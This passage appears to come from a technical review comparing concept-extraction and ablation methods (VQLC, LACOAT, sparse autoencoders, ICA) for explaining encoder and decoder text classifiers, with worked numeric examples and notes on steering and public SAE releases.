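The codebook avoids the quadratic growth in memory that limits Ward clustering. Yu and colleagues measured running time and memory use on a Qwen model's activations for film reviews. LACOAT took about three and a half hours for 100,000 activations. It needed 229 GB of memory for 200,000 and failed on larger sets. VQLC processed 500,000 in about nine minutes with 2.5 GB. K-means was slightly faster at seven minutes but used 17.5 GB.

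The memory figures aren't entirely comparable, because LACOAT ran on CPUs and the other two on GPUs, but on larger datasets the difference in memory use would soon outweigh this. The limit on Ward clustering applies to encoders as well, since it doesn't depend on the direction of attention.

#### Confidence changes

The main comparison used two fine-tuned encoders and two prompted decoders, Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen2.5-3B. The table gives the average change in confidence after projecting out the concept each method assigned to the classification token or final token.

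| Task | Method | BERT | RoBERTa | Llama 2 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | VQLC | 0.749 | 0.726 | 0.028 | 0.195 |
| | K-means | 0.504 | 0.718 | 0.010 | 0.203 |
| | LACOAT | 0.748 | 0.722 | 0.026 | 0.196 |
| Film reviews | VQLC | 0.495 | 0.493 | 0.060 | 0.090 |
| | K-means | 0.508 | 0.499 | 0.023 | 0.063 |
| | LACOAT | 0.502 | 0.484 | 0.041 | 0.063 |
| Toxic comments | VQLC | 0.479 | 0.466 | 0.123 | 0.168 |
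| | K-means | 0.482 | 0.483 | 0.050 | 0.157 |
| | LACOAT | 0.480 | 0.481 | 0.080 | 0.167 |

VQLC has a larger effect on the encoder than on either decoder. Averaged over the three tasks, it changes confidence by 0.562 on RoBERTa, 0.151 on Qwen2.5 and 0.070 on Llama 2. Yu and colleagues say that VQLC's gains are clearest on decoders, but they mean its gains over other methods on the same model. It has the largest effect in five of the six decoder cases, though its lead over LACOAT across all six averages only about 0.015.

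Two of the five wins are also negligible. VQLC leads LACOAT by 0.002 on news with Llama 2 and by 0.001 on toxic comments with Qwen2.5, where VQLC's results varied by 0.016 between random seeds. The clearer improvements are on film reviews with both decoders and on toxic comments with Llama 2.

#### Label flips in other decoders

VQLC was also run on Qwen3.5-2B and Gemma-3-4B to compare it with SAEs that other groups had published for those models. With these results included, the difference between encoders and decoders looks much less uniform. The table gives VQLC's label-flip rates on all six models.

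| Task | BERT | RoBERTa | Llama 2 | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3.5-2B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 87.9% | 87.5% | 35.4% | 19.6% | 60.5% | 17.6% |
| Film reviews | 48.0% | 45.6% | 36.9% | 8.3% | 44.2% | 2.7% |
| Toxic comments | 49.8% | 43.6% | 13.6% | 15.8% | 56.8% | 12.2% |

On film reviews, Qwen3.5-2B's rate is close to RoBERTa's, while Gemma's is very low. On toxic comments, Qwen3.5-2B's rate is higher than either encoder's. The differences among decoders are thus as large as the typical difference between a decoder and an encoder. VQLC would have seemed to carry over well if only Qwen3.5-2B had been tested, and hardly at all if only Gemma had been.

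Confidence still changes less in Qwen3.5-2B than in RoBERTa. The change is 0.444 compared with 0.726 on news, and about 0.3 compared with almost 0.5 on the other two tasks. How far the decoder falls behind the encoder therefore depends on the measure, as it also does for Llama 2 on film reviews.

#### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

How VQLC compares with SAEs depends on the ablation method. When Yu and colleagues removed the average activation of the tokens that share a feature, VQLC had a larger effect than SAEs in all six cases. On film reviews with Qwen3.5-2B, for example, this ablation flipped 44.2% of the labels with VQLC and 2.1% with the SAE vectors.

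Switching off the five most active of the SAE's own features gave a less one-sided result. It changed confidence more than VQLC did on toxic comments with Qwen3.5-2B (0.327 vs. 0.304) and on news with Gemma (0.229 vs. 0.180), but VQLC flipped twice as many labels on the toxic comments.

VQLC had an advantage because it learned its codebook from the task's training data, while the SAEs were general-purpose. The comparison is therefore better evidence on whether to use an existing SAE or train something for the task than on how codebooks compare with SAEs in general. Comparing VQLC with ClassifSAE would have been fairer, since ClassifSAE also learns from the task.

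VQLC gives the reader fewer concepts to interpret than an SAE does. For news with Qwen3.5-2B, VQLC used 399 concepts, compared with 1,834 when counting the most active SAE features and 176,251 when counting each combination of five active features as a concept.

#### Do the explanations look right?

A large effect doesn't guarantee that a concept makes sense as an explanation. Yu and colleagues had three language models (Claude Haiku, Gemini Flash and DeepSeek) rank the concepts from VQLC, K-means and LACOAT as explanations. They gave these judges each text and its predicted label, using 50 texts for each of the 12 combinations of task and model in the main comparison.

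VQLC had the best average rank in eight cases: all three with BERT, two with RoBERTa and all three with Qwen2.5. It did not rank first in any of the three Llama 2 cases, although it had the largest ablation effect in all of them. On news, the judges strongly preferred K-means, which had the smallest effect of any method on any model, 0.010. Agreement among the judges was also lowest in that case, at 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1.

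The judges knew the predicted label and looked for a plausible reason behind it, but they could not tell whether the model used the concept. Still, the results for Llama 2 suggest that the concept with the largest effect on a decoder can be less convincing to readers.

### Can another model use the concepts?

In *ConSim*, Poché and colleagues measured something closer to the purpose of an explanation, which is to help someone anticipate what a classifier will do. A language model plays the part of the user. It first reads a description of the task and a list of the concepts that matter most for each class. In some versions it then sees example texts with the classifier's answers and the concepts behind each one. Finally, it has to predict the classifier's answers to new texts without any explanation. Its score is

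simulatability = share of new texts for which the simulator's guess equals the classifier's answer

The researchers tested a fine-tuned encoder (DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT), a fine-tuned encoder-decoder (T5) and a prompted decoder (Llama-3-8B). The tasks were to identify occupations in biographies, sentiment in two datasets of film reviews, and emotions in tweets. The researchers ran 24,560 combinations of model, task, method and prompt, using GPT-4o-mini as the simulator, for about seven dollars in total.

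The study compared five ways of extracting concepts with two baselines. One baseline treats each number in the activation as a concept ("no extraction"), and the other gives the simulator no explanation. The study also used versions of DistilBERT and T5 fine-tuned with non-negative activations, so that it could include NMF.

Scores from different classifiers aren't comparable, because some classifiers are easier to predict than others. Poché and colleagues therefore treated each combination of settings as a vote and ranked the methods by how many other methods each one beat. Rank 1 is best, and some methods are tied.

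| Classifier | NMF | SAE | ICA | No extraction | No explanation | PCA | SVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | – | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| DistilBERT, non-negative | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| T5 | – | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| T5, non-negative | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Llama-3-8B | – | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 6 |

SAEs and ICA do well on every classifier, including the decoder, while PCA and SVD do badly, so the choice of method carries over better here than in the ablation experiments. On Llama, giving no explanation ties for last place, whereas on the ordinary DistilBERT it ranks above PCA, SVD and the version with no extraction. But the non-negative DistilBERT resembles Llama here, so the difference can't be attributed to encoders and decoders in general. The ranks also don't show how much an explanation helps, because a method can come first by a fraction of a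 percentage point.

NMF ranked first overall, and it still ranked first when a smaller set of experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro as simulators instead. However, the researchers could test NMF only on the two modified models, so its rank is not evidence of how well it works on decoders. For models with negative activations, they recommend SAEs, or ICA as the simplest option.

ICA's high rank conflicts with the results of Le Bail and colleagues, where its concepts flipped only 3.7% of Llama 3.1's labels and had almost no coherence. The two studies used different versions of Llama. Poché and colleagues also allowed up to 500 concepts instead of 20. They described each concept to the simulator in a few words, so the simulator didn't receive the full texts whose similarity the coherence score measures. A concept can therefore score low on coherence and still help a simulator.

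#### When the simulator ignores the explanation

A capable simulator can often predict a classifier's answer by doing the task itself. Suppose the classifier and the simulator each label 90% of film reviews correctly and make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right (81%) or both are wrong (1%), so the simulator predicts the classifier's answer 82% of the time without any information about how the classifier works.

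Poché and colleagues found that adding explanations made no statistically significant difference to GPT-4o-mini's score when they used the real class names. They suspect that the model took a shortcut and ignored the concepts. When they replaced the names with labels such as "Class_0", explanations clearly helped.

But this improvement doesn't necessarily mean that the explanations show how the classifier works. If the explanation for "Class_0" lists words about operations, the simulator can infer that the class is "surgeon" and then do the task itself as before. The problem is most serious in the version without example answers, because a simulator that receives neither examples nor explanations has no information about what "Class_0" means. Any explanation that reveals the class name will then look very useful, even if it doesn't show why the classifier gives one answer rather than another.

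A stricter test would give the simulator the list of classes and score it only on texts that the classifier gets wrong. In the biographies example, the simulator would have to predict that the classifier labels a male nurse "surgeon", and knowing the right answer wouldn't help. Researchers could run this test with and without explanations on an encoder and a decoder that make similar numbers of mistakes. The difference in scores would show whether a user can learn something about each model from the concepts that the user couldn't learn from the task alone.

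## Why do the results differ between encoders and decoders?

Removing a concept usually changes an encoder's labels more than a decoder's, but the experiments that show this gap didn't treat the two kinds of model alike. The researchers fine-tuned every encoder but only prompted many of the decoders. In one study, they also took encoder and decoder activations from different points in the network. These choices could produce much of the gap on their own. Three properties of decoder activations may add to it, though the evidence for them is weaker.

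### Fine-tuned encoders and prompted decoders

Fine-tuning makes a classifier highly confident in its answers. If an ablation then erases all information about the label from the activation, and the k classes are equally likely, confidence in the original answer falls from nearly 1 to about 1/k, a change of 1 − 1/k. The confidence changes that Yu and colleagues measured with VQLC on the two encoders are close to this value.

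| Task | Classes | 1 − 1/k | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 4 | 0.75 | 0.749 | 0.726 |
| Film reviews | 2 | 0.50 | 0.495 | 0.493 |
| Toxic comments | 2 | 0.50 | 0.479 | 0.466 |

Erasure alone may not explain the label flips. A head that gave every news article the same topic would flip about 75% of the labels, but about 88% flipped. The ablation must therefore also push some articles away from their original topic.

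A prompted decoder may be less sure of its answer to begin with. If its confidence is 0.60 on a two-class task, it can lose only 0.10 before it is guessing. A fairer measure would divide the loss by the largest loss that guessing would cause:

relative change = (p − p′) / (p − 1/k)

where p and p′ are the confidence in the original label before and after the ablation. An encoder that drops from 0.99 to 0.50 and a decoder that drops from 0.60 to 0.50 would both score 1.

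However, low initial confidence can't explain the decoders' lower label-flip rates, because a nearly undecided model should change its answer more easily. On news, VQLC flipped between 17.6% and 60.5% of the decoders' labels.

We can also look for an effect of fine-tuning among decoders alone. Le Bail and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J (6 billion parameters) on 10,000 to 30,000 examples per task, but for Mistral (7 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) they trained only a soft prompt, on 4,000 examples. HI-Concept flipped more labels on GPT-J than on the other two models, as one would expect if fine-tuning makes concepts easier to ablate. But the plain SAE flipped the fewest on GPT-J, and ClassifSAE flipped the most on Llama 3.1. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't have the same effect with every method, although these three models also differ in their original training.

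### Problems specific to the Llama 2 experiments

Prompting caused further problems when Yu and colleagues applied LACOAT to toxic comments. For Llama 2, the most salient token fell in a cluster of the predicted class 44.28% of the time, compared with about 99% for the three encoders. Yu and colleagues point out that Llama 2 often didn't give a usable label. Its safety filter blocked many comments, which they had to skip, so the remaining sample probably contained fewer of the most offensive ones.

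They also had to extract a label from free text. They counted a response as non-toxic only if it contained "non-toxic" in one of three spellings, and as toxic if it contained some variation of "toxic". Taken literally, this rule would label the answer "This comment is not toxic" as toxic.

Yu and colleagues also used different numbers of clusters on this task, 600 for the encoders and 200 for Llama 2. Using fewer clusters tends to make each one larger and more likely to mix the two classes, and a mixed cluster can't count as a match. They state that 83% of Llama 2's last-layer clusters belonged to a single class, but their counts of 69 non-toxic, 21 toxic and 109 mixed clusters give 45%.

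The researchers clustered words together with classification tokens for the encoders, but apparently clustered only the last token of each prompt for Llama 2. The results at the embedding layer support this reading. Every prompt ends with the same token, and no attention has taken place yet, so that token's activation should be identical for every review. Clustering identical activations into 400 groups can easily produce one enormous cluster and 399 clusters of one review each.

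The film-review results seem to fit this pattern. Of the 400 clusters, 399 belong to a single class and one is mixed. If each of the 399 held one review, they would cover 2.9% of the 13,878 training reviews, close to the reported match of 2.88%. LACOAT's classifier for assigning activations to clusters was right 97.55% of the time, but it could achieve that by always choosing the enormous mixed cluster.

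The middle layers don't offer a fair comparison between encoders and decoders. At BERT's layer 6, the classifier can often identify a cluster from the word itself. At Llama 2's layer 16, every activation comes from the same word in the prompt, so the classifier has to separate whole reviews. Its much lower accuracy there may reflect this harder task rather than a weakness of decoders. The last layer allows a better comparison because the encoders' only salient token there is the classification token.

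### Settings chosen on an encoder

Yu and colleagues tested VQLC's main settings on RoBERTa with news articles. The default codebook of 400 vectors flipped 87.9% of the labels, compared with 81.8% for 200 vectors and 78.9% for 800. The default also did better than other values of the weight that keeps activations close to their codebook vector, and better than a version that didn't replace unused vectors.

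They then used the same settings for the decoders. A different codebook size might suit a decoder better, and on RoBERTa this choice alone changed the result by nine points. Tuning probably wouldn't close a gap of 50 points or more, but it could matter on film reviews and toxic comments, where some of the gaps are smaller.

### A layer that can undo the ablation

In the study by Le Bail and colleagues, only the classification head ran after the ablation in an encoder, whereas a decoder still had to run a complete Transformer block, which can bring the removed concept back.

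Suppose a biography mentions surgery several times. Just before the last block, the final token has an activation that adds 2 to the score for "surgeon". The last block then attends to the word "surgery" earlier in the text and adds another 1. The model also has a fixed bias of −0.5, and it answers "surgeon" if the total is positive.

| Ablation | From the final token | From the last block | Bias | Total | Label |
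|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | −0.5 | 2.5 | surgeon |
| Before the last block | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | surgeon |
| After the last block | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | nurse |

The concept contributes to the decision in both ablations, but only the later one flips the label, because the decoder's remaining computation can compensate for the earlier one. An encoder can't compensate in this way if the ablation comes right before the head, since no layers remain in between.

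This could lower the flip rates of all five decoders in the study. It probably matters least for HI-Concept, whose training runs the remaining layers and rewards concepts that still change the output after them. The extra block also doesn't prevent large effects, because HI-Concept flipped 59.3% of GPT-J's labels on film reviews. And VQLC took last-layer activations from both kinds of model and still had a smaller effect on most decoders, though it compared fine-tuned encoders with prompted decoders. Each study thus leaves open the explanation that the other one controls for:

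| Comparison | Both fine-tuned? | Same extraction point? | Similar size? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LACOAT, encoders and Llama 2 | No | Yes | No |
| VQLC, encoders and decoders | No | Yes | No |
| Five methods, DeBERTa and Pythia 410M | Yes | No | Yes |

### The closest match

HI-Concept flipped 34% of DeBERTa's labels and 17% of the smaller Pythia's. Size, accuracy and prompting can't account for much of this difference. DeBERTa has 304 million parameters and the smaller Pythia has 410 million. Le Bail and colleagues fine-tuned both models on the same four tasks and extracted 20 concepts from each model. Pythia's accuracy was at most 1.5 percentage points lower on each task.

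But this gap comes entirely from the news task. On the other three tasks, the average is 18.0% for DeBERTa and 20.1% for Pythia. Among the other methods, the plain SAE flipped slightly more labels on DeBERTa, while ICA, ConceptSHAP and ClassifSAE flipped slightly more on Pythia. If causal attention or next-token training made concepts harder to ablate in general, we would expect most methods to have a gap in the same direction.

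Even this pair differs in several ways. The activations come from different points, and Pythia must select a digit from among all the tokens in its vocabulary, while DeBERTa has a head with one output per class. The two models were also trained on different text, and DeBERTa-v3 was trained to detect words that another model had replaced, rather than to fill in hidden words as BERT was.

DeBERTa and Pythia also had different amounts of fine-tuning. DeBERTa was fine-tuned on 120,000 news articles and Pythia on 60,000, counting repeats. For film reviews, the figures were 20,000 for DeBERTa and 60,000 for Pythia. On both tasks, HI-Concept flipped more labels for the model fine-tuned on more examples. This wasn't true for offensive tweets, where DeBERTa had fewer examples but a slightly higher flip rate. With only four tasks and one random seed, this is weak evidence that the amount of fine-tuning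 explains the difference between the models.

Encoders can also differ greatly from one another. When Yu and colleagues applied LACOAT to language inference, 82% of RoBERTa's last-layer clusters belonged to a single class, compared with 58% of XLM-R's and none of BERT's. They suggest that BERT may not have captured the task, but its accuracy was 84.00%, almost the same as XLM-R's 84.54%. A researcher who compared only BERT with a decoder could easily have mistaken a peculiarity of BERT for a property of encoders.

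A cleaner experiment would compare an encoder and a decoder that differ in as little else as possible. The Ettin suite (2025) offers pairs of encoders and decoders trained on identical data. Researchers could give both models in a pair the same kind of classification head, fine-tune them on the same examples and extract concepts right before the head, using several random seeds. Any remaining difference in results would have to come from the direction of attention or the training objective. Extracting concepts one block earlier in both models would then show how much a later layer can repair.

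### Predicting the next token

A decoder's last-layer activations are used only to predict the next token. After "New", the prediction may be "York", and the activation no longer has to represent the word "New" itself. Two words with different meanings can therefore have similar activations if the same words tend to follow them. Clusters of last-layer activations may then contain words that seem unrelated, because the clusters reflect which words come next.

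This should do less harm at the final token of a classification prompt if the next token is the label. But a chat model might begin its answer with "The" or "Based", so the activation at the end of the prompt has to predict that word, and the label appears only several tokens later. Yu and colleagues searched Llama 2's responses for the class names, so this may have happened in their experiments. Le Bail and colleagues avoided the problem by training their decoders to answer with a single digit.

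The obvious remedy is to take activations from an earlier layer, where the model has computed the answer but not yet converted it into a particular word. In the LACOAT experiments, the match between the salient token's cluster and Llama 2's label peaked at layer 24 of 32 on both tasks.

| Task | Layer 12 | Layer 16 | Layer 20 | Layer 24 | Layer 28 | Layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 22.11% | 64.18% | 70.63% | 75.64% | 71.30% | 71.02% |
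| Toxic comments | 32.10% | 42.91% | 45.83% | 46.93% | 46.43% | 44.28% |

The encoders show almost no such decline. On film reviews, RoBERTa reaches 92.84% at layer 8 of 12 and stays above 99% from layer 9 onwards. One would expect this contrast if next-token prediction pushes out information about the label. But the decline in Llama 2 is small, so moving to layer 24 would leave most of the gap.

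ClassifSAE gives less reason to move to an earlier layer. Le Bail and colleagues trained it separately at every layer of two fine-tuned decoders, Pythia 1B on news articles and GPT-J on offensive tweets. Recovery accuracy generally fell towards the earlier layers and also dipped in the middle of GPT-J. They explain that the final token's activation at those depths doesn't yet contain all the information about the sentence and hasn't specialised in the classification task.

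The coherence of the concepts improved less regularly towards the last layers. In GPT-J, it also peaked at intermediate depths, where recovery accuracy was lower. Le Bail and colleagues suggest that the model may organise ideas coherently there before it aligns them with the output. Someone who wants recognisable ideas might therefore choose an earlier layer than someone who wants to reproduce the labels.

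Ablating a concept at an earlier layer also leaves more later blocks that can restore it. If ablating a concept in the middle of a decoder has little effect, the model may not use the concept, or later blocks may restore it. Removing the concept from every token, not only the final one, would help distinguish these explanations, because later blocks then couldn't copy it from other tokens.

### Activations that point the same way

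A language model's activations often lie in a narrow cone, so even unrelated texts have activations with high cosine similarity. Researchers call this anisotropy. Yu and colleagues use it to explain why LACOAT's classifier makes more mistakes in the last layer, citing Kawin Ethayarajh's 2019 comparison of BERT, ELMo and GPT-2.

A high cosine similarity doesn't have to mean that two activations are hard to tell apart. Take a positive review with the activation (10, 1) and a negative one with (10, −1). Their cosine similarity is

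(10 · 10 + 1 · (−1)) / (√101 · √101) = 99/101 ≈ 0.98

The activations (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a mean of (10, 0). Subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine similarity is −1. The original activations looked nearly identical because they share a large component, even though they already differed between praise and criticism.

Subtracting the same mean from every activation doesn't change the distance between any two of them. Ward clustering and k-means group activations by distance, so a shared offset can't affect the clusters they find. It can affect methods that use cosine similarity or multiply an activation by a concept vector. The k-means baseline in the VQLC study learned its clusters by distance but assigned new activations to them by cosine similarity, so an offset could affect the assignments. This baseline had the smallest effect on confidence in all three Llama 2 cases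 but the largest on news with Qwen2.5, so the offset doesn't seem to be a problem for decoders in general.

A shared offset can also spoil an ablation. Suppose the average activation of the positive reviews is (10, 1), and we use it as the concept vector for praise. We then want to remove praise from an enthusiastic review with the activation (10, 2). The result depends on whether we subtract the overall mean from the concept vector first:

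| Concept vector | What remains of (10, 2) after projection |
|---|---|
| (10, 1), the cluster average | (−0.10, 0.99) |
| (0, 1), the cluster average minus the overall mean | (10, 0) |

Ablating the plain average removes the shared component but only half of the praise component, so a classifier that uses only the praise component still outputs "positive". Ablating the centred vector removes all of the praise component and nothing else. LACOAT and VQLC both use plain averages, so a large shared offset could explain some of the low flip rates on decoders. Repeating the ablations with centred vectors would be an easy way to test this, because it needs no new clustering.

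The evidence that anisotropy explains the gap is weak so far. On film reviews, the correct cluster was among the classifier's top five guesses about as often for Llama 2 (94.88%) as for BERT (94.24%), so clusters seem equally crowded in both kinds of model. Since a shared offset doesn't change the distances between points, the classifier's mistakes must come from clusters that lie close together even after centring.

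Several methods already deal with the offset. ICA subtracts the mean, and an SAE's learned offset can take on the same role. Le Bail and colleagues also divided the SAE's reconstruction error by the activation's squared distance from the batch mean:

error = ‖h − ĥ‖² / ‖h − h̄‖²

Without this step, a reconstruction could look excellent just by getting the shared part right. In the example, rebuilding every activation as (10, 0) gives a squared error of only 1, compared with a squared length of 101. But each activation's squared distance from the mean is also 1, so the reconstruction captures none of the difference between the reviews.

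Centring may be necessary in a decoder, but it isn't enough to match the results on an encoder. ICA centres the activations, and its recovery accuracy on tweet sentiment still fell from 98.58% on BERT to 84.40% on Llama 3.1.

### A few extreme values

In many large decoders, a few dimensions have values hundreds of times larger than the rest, especially at the first token. Attention heads often direct much of their attention to that token even when it carries no useful information, so researchers call it an attention sink. Encoders can also have dimensions with unusually large values.

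Extreme values distort clustering because squared distances give them so much weight. Suppose four reviews have the activations below, where the first number is large in every review and unrelated to sentiment.

| Review | Activation | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| A | (100, 1) | positive |
| B | (101, −1) | negative |
| C | (103, 1) | positive |
| D | (104, −1) | negative |

The squared distance from A to B is 1² + 2² = 5, and from A to C it is 3² = 9. Clustering would put A with B and C with D, so each cluster would mix the two sentiments. If we divide each dimension by its standard deviation, which is about 1.58 for the first and 1 for the second, the squared distance from A to B becomes 4.4 and from A to C becomes 3.6. Clustering would then put A with C.

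Subtracting the mean wouldn't have helped, because the problem is how widely the first number varies. Rescaling can make the clusters worse if only a few dimensions matter, because it gives every dimension the same weight, including those that contain only noise.

Reconstruction has the same problem. Making a large value slightly more accurate can reduce an SAE's squared error more than getting a small one right, even if only the small one affects the label. Dividing the whole error by one number, as in the formula above, doesn't change the relative weight of the dimensions.

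ICA rescales its components to the same variance, but usually only after PCA has kept the directions with the most variance. With 20 concepts, a few extreme dimensions could take up several of the directions PCA keeps. This might be why ICA loses more of Llama 3.1's labels, although recovery accuracy alone isn't enough to confirm it.

Using only the token before the label, as Le Bail and colleagues did, prevents extreme values at the first token from directly distorting the concepts. Methods that cluster words from the whole text are more exposed to this distortion, but they can leave out the first token.

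VQLC offers some indirect evidence. It initializes its codebook with widely spaced vectors, starting with the activation farthest from the mean, so it will pick any outliers early. Yu and colleagues compared this initialization with a random one and measured how many labels flipped.

| Model and task | Far apart | Random |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, film reviews | 45.6% | 29.3% |
| RoBERTa, news topics | 87.5% | 80.1% |
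| Qwen2.5, film reviews | 8.3% | 7.3% |
| Qwen2.5, news topics | 19.6% | 22.6% |

Starting with codebook vectors that are far apart clearly helps on RoBERTa. On Qwen2.5, it makes little difference on film reviews and does slightly worse than starting with random vectors on news. Outliers in the decoder's activations would produce this pattern, but VQLC normalises the activations before comparing them with the codebook, which should reduce their influence.

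A direct test would start by measuring how much each dimension contributes to the variance of the activations. If a few dimensions account for most of the variance, researchers could rescale those dimensions, learn the concepts again and convert the concept vectors back to the original scale before the ablation. If flip rates then rose in the decoder but not in the encoder, that would show that extreme values had caused part of the gap.

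## What changes when the model generates text instead of choosing a label?

A classifier makes one prediction per text. A generator makes one per token, and each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next. If a model writes the tokens y₁ to y_T after a prompt x, the probability of the whole text is a product of separate predictions:

p(y₁, …, y_T | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

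The concepts have to come from every token because no single position represents the decision. Their importance depends on which output token we want to explain. In the library by Poché and colleagues, users generate the text first and then select the token they want to explain.

### One sentence, word by word

Suppose a decoder describes someone on a hospital ward by writing "She works as a nurse." For each word, the table shows how far its score exceeded the main alternative's and how much two concepts contributed to that lead. The numbers are invented, and the contributions are additive.

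| Word written | Main alternative | Feminine | HospitalCare | Everything else | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She | He | 1.0 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.8 |
| works | is | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| as | for | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| a | the | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| nurse | surgeon | 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.7 |

The concept "feminine" determines two of the five words and has no effect on the other three. Its average contribution of 0.38 hides this difference. Poché and colleagues omit global importance scores from their generation example because they consider such scores less informative for generators.

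If we ablate "Feminine" only when the model chooses the last word, the lead falls from 0.7 to −0.2 and the sentence becomes "She works as a surgeon." If we ablate it only at the first word, the model writes "He" instead. The text before the last word is then "He works as a", so "Feminine" contributes nothing there and the lead is again −0.2. The sentence becomes "He works as a surgeon", even though we ablated nothing when the model chose "surgeon".

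To measure the effect on one word, we can force the model to keep its original text and compare the word's probability with and without concept j:

Δ(j, t) = log p(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1}) − log p_without j(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1})

If "nurse" and "surgeon" were the only candidates, ablating "Feminine" at the last step would lower the probability of "nurse" from 67% to 45%. Forcing the model to keep the original text prevents an ablation from affecting later predictions by changing the words before them. The ablation can still affect those predictions through attention, because later tokens can attend to the altered activation.

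Alternatively, the model can generate text freely after the ablation, which shows what a user would see. But a label-flip rate no longer makes sense, because once the texts generated with and without the ablation diverge, the model predicts each later word from different preceding text. The texts must instead be judged as a whole, usually by another language model.

Scoring every concept for every token also takes far more computation. Ablating 20 concepts one at a time takes 20 runs for a label but 4,000 for a text of 200 tokens. With 32,768 concepts, the same text would take about 6.5 million runs, so researchers have to use gradients or test only active concepts.

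### Changing a concept while the model writes

Experiments on generators often use steering, which adds a concept instead of removing it. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, use an SAE and set the coefficient of one feature to a fixed value α at every token. They then add back whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Since the SAE rebuilds activations as a weighted sum, the result simplifies to

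h_new = h + (α − u_f) v_f

where u_f is the feature's original coefficient and v_f its concept vector. Setting α to 0 removes the feature, and a large α forces it on.

Adding the reconstruction error back matters more in text generation than in classification, because a poor reconstruction would disturb every token rather than a single label, and each disturbed token would become input for later ones. With the error added back, setting α equal to u_f leaves the activation unchanged.

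### Sparse autoencoders for any text

A set of 20 concepts may be enough to explain how a model sorts news into four topics. But a model that generates text might write anything from a recipe to a contract, so nobody can list the relevant concepts in advance. Researchers therefore usually use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with tens of thousands of features, trained on large collections of general text. The training needs no labels, and once someone has published an SAE, others can use it on any prompt without training their own.

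A set of concepts learned on one task, like VQLC's or ClassifSAE's, covers the distinctions that matter in that task's data. Most of a general SAE's features represent other subjects, and its training doesn't reward features for affecting any particular decision. A general SAE may also split an idea that matters for the task into many features or miss it.

*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares five public releases, including its own SAEs for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models. The residual stream is the running total to which each layer adds its output. A transcoder is a related network that predicts the output of part of a layer from that part's input.

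| Release | Models | Training text | Where the SAEs apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | SlimPajama | residual stream, attention and MLP outputs, transcoders |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 | proprietary | same as Llama Scope |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 | proprietary | same as Llama Scope |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | proprietary | residual stream |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | instruction-tuned Qwen3 | FineWeb-Edu | residual stream, attention and MLP outputs |

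*Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers every layer of seven models, the largest with 35 billion parameters. Its sparse autoencoders have between 32,000 and 128,000 features, with 50 or 100 active at each token. Six of the seven are base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, so someone who wants to explain a chat assistant may have to use features learned from a different version of the model.

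Public SAEs also miss part of what the activations contain, and the missing part could include the concept someone is looking for. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested two Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 6 of Gemma-2-2B on Wikipedia text. The one with about 38 active features per token left 22.6% of the variance unexplained, and the one with about 76 left 18.6%.

The list of features is also not unique. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that SAEs trained on the same data from different random seeds learn substantially different features. Other work found that the spaces these features span are similar. Two SAEs could therefore capture much the same information but yield different explanations of the same sentence.

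### What a feature detects and what it promotes

An SAE feature has an encoder vector, which determines when the feature is active, and a concept vector, which determines what the feature adds to the activation. A feature might be active whenever the text is about a hospital but have little effect on which word the model predicts next. Another might be active after "works as a" in any biography and raise the scores of occupation words.

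In a classification prompt, the final token comes just before the label, so a feature that describes the text as negative may also promote the word "negative". In free text, the features that describe the preceding text can differ from those that promote the next word. For example, after "The surgeon put down the", the preceding text is about surgery, but the model has to predict the name of an object.

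A feature's label is usually based on the texts that activate it, so the label can accurately describe what the feature detects but be of little help in predicting what happens when we amplify or remove it.

### Reading a vector as a list of words

A decoder offers a way to check what a concept promotes. It turns its final activation h into a score for each word w in the vocabulary by multiplying h with a vector g(w) that belongs to that word:

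score(w) = h · g(w)

We can put a concept vector v in place of h. Suppose v is (1, 2), g("nurse") is (1, 1) and g("surgeon") is (1, −1). Then v · g("nurse") is 3 and v · g("surgeon") is −1. Adding the concept raises the score of "nurse" and lowers that of "surgeon", which we can compute without running the model on any text. Poché and colleagues include this method in their library to list the vocabulary tokens with the highest scores for each concept.

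A fine-tuned encoder's concepts can't be translated into words as directly. Its classification head gives only class scores, so we can see that a concept supports "negative" but not whether it stands for boredom or bad acting. BERT also has an output layer from its original training that predicts masked words. But fine-tuning may have changed the activations so that this layer no longer fits them, and the layer was never trained to predict words from the classification token.

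Concepts may be easier to interpret in a decoder because multiplying a concept vector by the model's output matrix gives a list of words the concept makes more likely. This helps most near the last layer, because the calculation skips all the layers between the concept and the output. For a concept vector from the middle of the network, the list may be meaningless, or later layers may use the concept in a way the list doesn't show. Some concepts also don't correspond to words. A feature for text inside quotation marks might promote a closing quotation mark, which is informative only to someone who already suspects what the feature does.

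### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both roles, detecting a concept in a text and steering a model to write about it. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers in two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from the published labels of Gemma Scope features, so each one had an SAE feature.

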